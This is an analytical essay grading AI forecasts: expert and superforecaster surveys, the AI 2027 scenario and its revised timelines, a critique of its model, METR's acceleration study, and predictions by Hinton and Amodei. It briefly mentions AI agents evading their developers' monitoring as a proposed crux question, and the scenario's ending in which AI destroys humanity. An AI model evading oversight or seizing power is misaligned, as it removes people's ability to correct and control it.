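The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the 60% forecast will receive a favorable Brier score, and the error will have been in the timing. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as recently as the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance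 that it would happen that year.

Another forecast was nearly reached while the survey was still open. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

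Events seem to have changed forecasters' views, which the tournament's debates did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where 8 means as much as a technology like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved, mainly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts.

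In the panel's forecast, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens in the later 2050s, since the experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065.

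The Institute misread one of its own questions in a similar way. It had asked experts what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario for AI progress as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario may be nearly certain that the slow scenario will get the most votes. The Institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

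### The AI Digest survey

Around the beginning of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. The respondents had chosen to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in a newsletter. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

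| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
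| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts of benchmarks, though many respondents had help from new scores that AI Digest added a few weeks after releasing the survey. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-Bench record to 71.7%. Even so, the FrontierMath forecast was much better than the LEAP panel's later ones. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who was more optimistic about progress than most of that panel, expected a score of only 32% by the end of 2026.

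The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple, when it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

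Other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI stopped rating that danger.

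People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate forecasts. This makes sense because some forecasters with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast, but think the scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do most people's jobs.

### Todd's comparison of four groups

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd ranked several groups by how well they had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

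Todd's ranking depends on which forecasts he counted. He begins with his own record, which consists of a March 2025 article and five forecasts he made on the LEAP panel. He then adds superforecasters' predictions of revenue, the AI 2027 scenario and a December 2024 survey of AI researchers. He doesn't give a rule for choosing these additions, and they don't all cover the same questions.

The comparison between experts, superforecasters and the public is the soundest part, because all three groups answered the panel's questions. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. As in the 2022 tournament, though, most of the misses share one cause. AI improved faster from 2024 than it had before, so forecasters who expected a return to the older trend were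 repeatedly wrong.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is the least secure of the four. The leaders did not answer these questions, so scoring them requires choosing among years of interviews and essays, in which predictions often have vague dates. Including Elon Musk's suggestion that AI would probably surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025 would make their record look worse.

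The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is well supported for test scores, mathematics and revenue. In the survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, and Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. But most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. AI 2027 described faster progress than nearly all of these forecasts, but by July 2026 actual progress was about 75% as fast as it described, according to a preliminary update by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

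### Does short-term skill carry over?

All of these scores come from questions that resolved within about three years. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cover decades and concern an event with no precedent, so a critic can reasonably doubt that a good record on short-term questions makes them more credible.

Plenty of evidence shows that people can forecast ordinary events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions, over periods from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the crowd had predicted, but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that superforecasters' skill in one subject doesn't necessarily transfer to another. AI may be particularly hard to forecast. Alexander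 calls it a "forecasting anomaly" because the methods that work elsewhere have produced underestimates every year. AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, have made the same error.

Always predicting "no change" can win short-term tournaments but may do harm over longer periods. If a disaster has a 3% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.0300 on the one-year question, and a forecaster who knows the true chance gets 0.0291. It would take thousands of such questions to tell them apart. Over 30 years, however, the chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.97^{30}$, or 60%, and the first forecaster still says 0%. The success of the "no change" rule on the tournament's first 38 questions shows that short-term scoring can reward this habit.

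Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AGI forecasting has no body of resolved forecasts against which to check calibration. Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters are limited in predicting rare or unprecedented events. Neither the superforecasters' records nor the AI experts' credentials make their respective estimates of 0.38% and 3% reliable.

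Besides ranking people, short-term questions can test the models of the world behind their long-term forecasts. Suppose an onlooker considers a model of rapid AI progress and a model of slow progress equally likely. The rapid model gave an Olympiad gold by 2025 a 40% chance, and the slow model gave it 2% (both numbers are invented). After the gold, the onlooker should favour the rapid model by 20 to one.

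That changes the long-term forecast too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP experts gave a median chance of 10% that AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Using these medians, the onlooker can raise their estimate from 6% before the Olympiad to about 9.6% after it without waiting until 2100 or considering anyone's reputation.

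The example also shows the limits of this reply. However many benchmarks AI masters, the onlooker's estimate can't rise above 10%, because benchmarks test only the speed of progress and not the 10% itself, which is where the tournament's superforecasters and experts disagreed most. Near-term questions could help with that disagreement if the two sides answered them differently, but such questions are scarce. The tournament's most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

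The Forecasting Research Institute has since brought together 22 people, some worried about AI risk and others sceptical, to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. A question about how often AI agents evade their developers' monitoring, for instance, bears more directly on their disagreement than one about another mathematics score.

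## AI 2027: a dated scenario, its grades and its revised dates

A scenario can test more of a person's view of the future than a question about one benchmark can, because it commits its writers to an order of events and a date for each. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote such a scenario, *AI 2027*, because they found that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, got many things wrong in an earlier scenario from 2021, but he correctly predicted training runs that cost $100 million and sweeping limits on AI chip exports. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative and co-founded AI Digest, the website that ran the survey of 421 forecasters.

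The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from automating all of its coding to having superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither and say their goal was "predictive accuracy".

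### What the scenario got right and wrong

The dates for many of the early claims have now passed. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in February 2026, and the AI Futures Project added some for 2026 in August. These are among the clearer ones:

| Claim | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
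| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over other AGI companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its leading AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The vaguer claims are harder to grade. AI 2027 predicts that AI agents acting as personal assistants will appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find users, and Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably count this as correct. It also describes OpenBrain's AI in late 2025 as "great at helping with AI research". Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that real AIs were helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of the research. They take little credit for a passage on training models to follow a written specification, because companies were already doing this when the scenario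 came out. They are unsure how to grade a prediction that extreme chatbot incidents would stop.

The AI Futures Project considers the mid-2026 part of the scenario "more of a miss". In addition to the error about China, that part describes OpenBrain as secure against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, a standard that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached.

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more generous. It concluded that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, a delay of only a month. But the SWE-Bench prediction was still unmet at the end of the year, when the best score was 80.9%. Even a one-month delay would mean that progress was at 83% of the predicted speed, because the scenario was about five months old at the end of August and those five months of predicted progress would have taken six.

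### Why the story takes place in 2027

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland confirmed that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median at that point. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but the story kept its original dates. Lifland's median was 2031.

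The authors still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but neither thought AGI would probably arrive by the end of it. This was not easy to see on their website, and on November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Lifland told AXRP that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people a hypothesis to examine, even if that hypothesis is unlikely. The story therefore needs to be tested separately from the authors' beliefs about when AGI will arrive. The mistake about China counts against the story. Testing the beliefs requires the authors' probabilities, which they have published and revised several times.

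### The dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, and comparing a date for one with a later date for another can make it look as though a forecaster has changed their mind. By AGI the authors mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they also call Top-Expert-Dominating AI. These are the two forecasters' medians for it:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
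|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the table's April 2026 dates are the January dates minus 1.5 years. The oldest entries are less reliable. For example, Lifland's 2060 is based on his having roughly agreed with another writer's probabilities. One of Kokotajlo's statements behind the 2027 entries was about automating 99% of fully remote jobs,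 which is close but not identical to this definition of AGI.

Automated Coder is an easier milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Its medians are:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

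The shift in April came partly from measurements. METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete had been growing faster than the forecasters assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also made a judgement, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, that an Automated Coder would need to manage tasks that take a human one year instead of three. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each would bring the date forward by about six months.

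The August forecasts come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, who introduced a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If $U$ is today's uplift and $U_{AC}$ is the uplift at which a company would prefer the AI to its engineers, and $U - 1$ doubles every $D$ months, then the wait is

$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U - 1}\right)$$

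Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, with a doubling time of 5 months. That gives $5 \times \log_2 19$, or about 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. His final median is earlier, mainly because the full model also includes AI speeding up AI research.

The result is sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody knows. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. The simple calculation would move to May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and to about September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

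Kokotajlo got similar dates from two other methods, based on task length and company revenue, and took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason, since the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Lifland's forecast is also much less certain than the median suggests. In August Lifland gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance after October 2070. Hardly any arrival date would count strongly against a forecast that wide. Kokotajlo's equivalent range, January 2027 to April 2030, is narrower and so easier to contradict.

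### The charge that the authors delayed doomsday

When the project released a new model around the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had backed away from their prediction. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The forecasters replied that they had never been confident about 2027, and they objected to the comparison of an old modal year with a new median. They also said the articles had presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's, because the model's website displayed results with Lifland's inputs by default.

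The table of AGI medians partly supports both accounts. The authors had postponed their dates, as the newspapers reported. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Because nine months had passed, Kokotajlo's expected wait for AGI grew by less, from a little over three years to about five. As the authors said, the change was much smaller than a comparison with the year in the title suggested. They admit that they had not displayed their old medians prominently, so they share the blame for the confusion. The medians are also dates for AGI, not for the destruction of humanity, which happens in only one of the scenario's endings.

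*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the mistaken version in October 2026, long after the news, reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. His median was actually 2028 before the scenario's publication and December 2030 in January. By October he had also moved his dates earlier twice.

The project later changed its website to display Kokotajlo's inputs by default. This reduced one kind of confusion, but it also moved the displayed forecast earlier, even though neither forecaster had changed any numbers.

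### Errors in the original model

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal made a more technical criticism after examining the code behind the scenario's timelines. The code forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until it reached the length a superhuman coder would have to handle.

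AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the code contained errors. With Lifland's inputs, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found, and a few smaller ones, moved this method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the shift. The project paid both critics $500.

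titotal's deeper objection concerned the shape of the curve. In one version of the model, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, even infinitely many doublings take only

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The curve therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Because the starting point can matter so little, the data have little influence on the model's forecast.

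The project agrees that its original argument for such a curve was underdeveloped, but it now thinks it should have given this kind of growth more than 45% weight. Because METR measures tasks in human time, an AI that outperformed humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite score, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that growth must speed up at some point if AI is to become that capable, but it doesn't establish that the speed-up has begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last.

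titotal also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theory or evidence behind it. Lifland's answer is that some decisions depend on a forecast anyway. Someone who enters law school is implicitly betting that AI will not replace most lawyers soon, and a flawed model may be better than an unexamined hunch. This defends making a model, but it gives no reason to trust the dates that this one produced.

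The corrections weakened the authors' own forecasts less than they weakened the model. Lifland had suspected that the model was missing something, and his median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's. But readers of the scenario had seen the model as support for 2027, and the corrected method supported that date much less.

Correcting a model also makes it harder to grade, because the result depends on the baseline. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the length of coding tasks that AI can do grew at 66% of the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. It grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario. The 66% figure is the fairer grade for the published prediction, because readers could only have acted on the graph they saw, but the 104% figure is more useful for judging the reasoning behind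 the model.

### Turning a scenario into a speed

The authors' main grade is a "pace of progress". A pace of 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. They then use the pace to stretch the rest of the story. The scenario began in April 2025, or 2025.25 in decimal years, so an event at time $s$ in the story should happen at

$$2025.25 + \frac{s - 2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

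In AI 2027, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move these events to late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which pushed the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

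The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had mostly kept pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider computing power less important than what AI can do, so they first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. This gave results from 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With the formula above, a pace of 58% puts full coding automation in April 2028 and a pace of 84% puts it in about May 2027, so the choice of average can move the date by almost a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo took their headline figure from the less flattering method, so they probably did not choose the method to look good.

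Pace is also a lenient measure. The pace on a benchmark would fall to zero only if AI stopped improving altogether or got worse, so almost any future in which AI advances will produce a positive percentage. Before calculating a pace, the authors use their judgement to decide whether events are heading in a different direction from the scenario. They don't compare the scenario with a simple extension of existing trends, which proved hard to beat in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so the 65% figure doesn't show whether the detailed scenario predicted any better than that.

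### What raised the grade in the summer

After Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to 75% in July 2026, the project gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

Comparing the August range with February's single figure of 65% exaggerates the change, because the range covers different choices of metrics and averages. February's results also ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on the averaging method. From the February range to the August range, the bottom rose by 12 percentage points and the top by 6.

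The project had also changed what it counted. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, left out a prediction about the computing budget of China's leading company for lack of data, and began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Removing old predictions can raise a grade without any progress. In a hypothetical example, five predictions have paces of 20%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, with a mean of 64%. If the grader drops the first one when it expires, the mean rises to 75%.

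The SWE-Bench prediction was far off, so dropping the mid-2025 benchmarks probably raised the grade. Dropping the computing predictions may have lowered it, since most of those had been close to correct. The project lists these changes but doesn't report what February's grade would have been under the new rules. Without that number, readers can't separate the effect of the changes from that of real progress.

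Some of the rise was certainly real. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined $100 billion in July, so the larger of them had at least $50 billion with five months of the year left. Lifland and Kokotajlo also attribute their July increase to new data. A fair reading is that progress sped up relative to the scenario, perhaps by about ten percentage points, and that the 90% deserves little weight.

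Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it is the wrong way to judge the whole scenario, because early mistakes would disappear from the grade as the predictions expired.

### Milestones that are hard to observe

The project has changed its main milestone twice, from the superhuman coder in April 2025 to Automated Coder at the end of that year, and then to the Superhuman AI Researcher by November 2026. The last is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

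Lifland's median forecast was 2030 for the superhuman coder in April 2025 and January 2030 for Automated Coder in August 2026. Lifland considers Automated Coder a somewhat easier milestone, so despite the similar dates, Lifland probably expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025. The AGI forecasts are better for following the authors' views over time because the definition of AGI has changed less.

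Automated Coder is also difficult to confirm. Its definition depends on which a company would keep if it had to choose between its engineers and its coding AI, and no company will have to make that choice. One reader of the August update asked how a measured speed-up could show that the milestone had been reached. An AI that makes engineers 20 times faster might still produce nothing useful without them. The authors' estimate that a 20-fold uplift is equivalent to an Automated Coder is therefore an assumption, and measuring that uplift would not prove that the milestone had been reached.

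Surveys could provide a partial test. OpenAI has asked its researchers how much they would give up to use the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the median researcher would give up about 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If researchers ever said they would give up all their human colleagues, that would be good evidence that the milestone had been reached, though it would show only what they believe.

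### Dates that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026 the authors decided that all their dates would assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, their supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of them had assumed there would be none. Nobody can therefore say exactly what the older dates were conditional on, and part of the difference between an old date and a new one may come from the change in assumption.

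The new rule is clearer, but if no Automated Coder exists by 2030, defenders of the forecast could blame regulation or company policy. If governments did impose a long pause, the forecast's condition would not be met, so the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

The excuse is weaker if the forecasters say in advance how much each slowdown should matter. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A day later, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research was continuing. Lifland also estimated the effect of Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for research. If the company kept this up throughout, it would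 postpone the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and AGI by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AGI by three and a half to five months. The forecasters therefore could not blame Anthropic's current measures for a forecast that was wrong by a year.

### Back to 2027

The newest forecast followed a METR study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests rose by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

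Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (roughly $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9$). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high in November. Lifland and colleagues say that if METR is right, the model failed a real test.

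All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%. The update's methods still give dates more than a year apart. The project's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, while extending the trend in Anthropic staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028.

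In the update, the team also says that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario gave a speed-up for algorithmic research, which is only part of overall progress, so the team used a model to reproduce the scenario's general trend and found that it reached 1.7 in about April 2027. Actual acceleration therefore reached that level in 19 months instead of 24, a pace of about 125%. In August, however, the team had judged AI's effect on research to be much further behind schedule than its other measures. Much of this large change in three months came from METR's new evidence about what was happening inside one company, and the change means that this part of the earlier grade was very uncertain. The team also built the comparison after seeing METR's result, so it is weaker evidence for the scenario than a figure published in 2025 would have been.

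Outsiders can check only part of this. A public graph shows the acceleration in test scores, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence for AI's share of it, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up their research. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the 1.7 would fall to 1.45.

Tadepalli thinks the true effect is smaller still. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used for training explains little of the acceleration, but it did not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and in one model, doubling the growth of that computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12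 times faster, because even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. The OpenAI survey implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, although this excludes any help researchers already got from the older model.

Tadepalli's other objection is about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AGI. People who expect this step to be slow usually argue that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings are no reason for them to change their minds. This is a strong objection to the AGI forecast, but it doesn't apply to the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

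Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is closer to the authors' view. The outcome will be only weak evidence of who was right. If the authors' "likely" means 60% and Mowshowitz's estimate is 45%, then they give a 40% and a 55% chance, respectively, that no such AI arrives in 2027. That outcome would favour Mowshowitz by less than 1.4 to one.

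## Deadlines set by company leaders and prominent researchers

The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities and keeps a record of how they change, but most of the well-known deadlines for AI come from onstage remarks or social media posts that give no probability or resolution criteria. Anyone grading such a deadline must first decide what the speaker meant, and that decision often determines whether the forecast is judged correct.

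### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), he called it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives his deadline as five years, or ten at most, and an online discussion, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, puts the outer limit at November 2026.

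Both dates have passed, and hospitals still want more radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, reports in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) that the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% in nine years. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025.

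These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, since fewer trainees would have made a shortage worse. They test his prediction less directly, because it was about how well AI would do the work. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, makes this distinction. Hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if software read every scan better, because regulations require a doctor or because the job includes other work, such as image-guided operations. AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton by the number of radiologists, so it tests a claim about jobs that he implied but did not state.

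Hinton's prediction was wrong if it meant a radiologist's whole job. If it meant reading certain kinds of image, it may have come true by the later deadline, though the radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Smithsonian Magazine that even an AI that was more accurate on average would make some mistakes that people wouldn't. In The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton concedes that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed, but says he was right about the direction. That last claim is hard to score because almost any improvement in the software would satisfy it.

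### Ninety percent of which code?

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), contains no definition of "the code".

The deadline for the 90% claim was therefore September 10, 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the claim that October in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using public statements and conversations with Anthropic employees. The first two rows below come from The Information, a technology news site, and the others from Greenblatt.

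| Which code | Share written by AI, autumn 2025 | Was the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| All code | About 40% | No |
| All code that reaches finished products | 20% to 25% | No |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | No |
| The same, on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Nearly, or yes |

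The top two rows are weak evidence, because The Information got the numbers by asking Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which based them on industry surveys. But the true figures would have to be more than twice as high for Amodei's claim to be true. He was answering a question about jobs in general, so "the code" most naturally meant code everywhere, or at least code that professionals write. On that reading he was badly wrong. Greenblatt used the more generous reading, code merged at Anthropic, and still found that the claim had failed.

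The 90% prediction missed only by months, however. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the prediction. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said that AI wrote all of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI produced "most of the code at major AI companies", which could mean 60% or 95%. His twelve-month claim is harder to fault because he said only what "may" happen.

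Amodei has never clearly conceded the miss. In September 2025 he said the share at Anthropic was "70, 80, 90%". The following month he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of its code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that it had happened "at least at some places". He also called it a "very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken it to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. The transcript supports this complaint, because he had said in 2025 that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and would become more productive.

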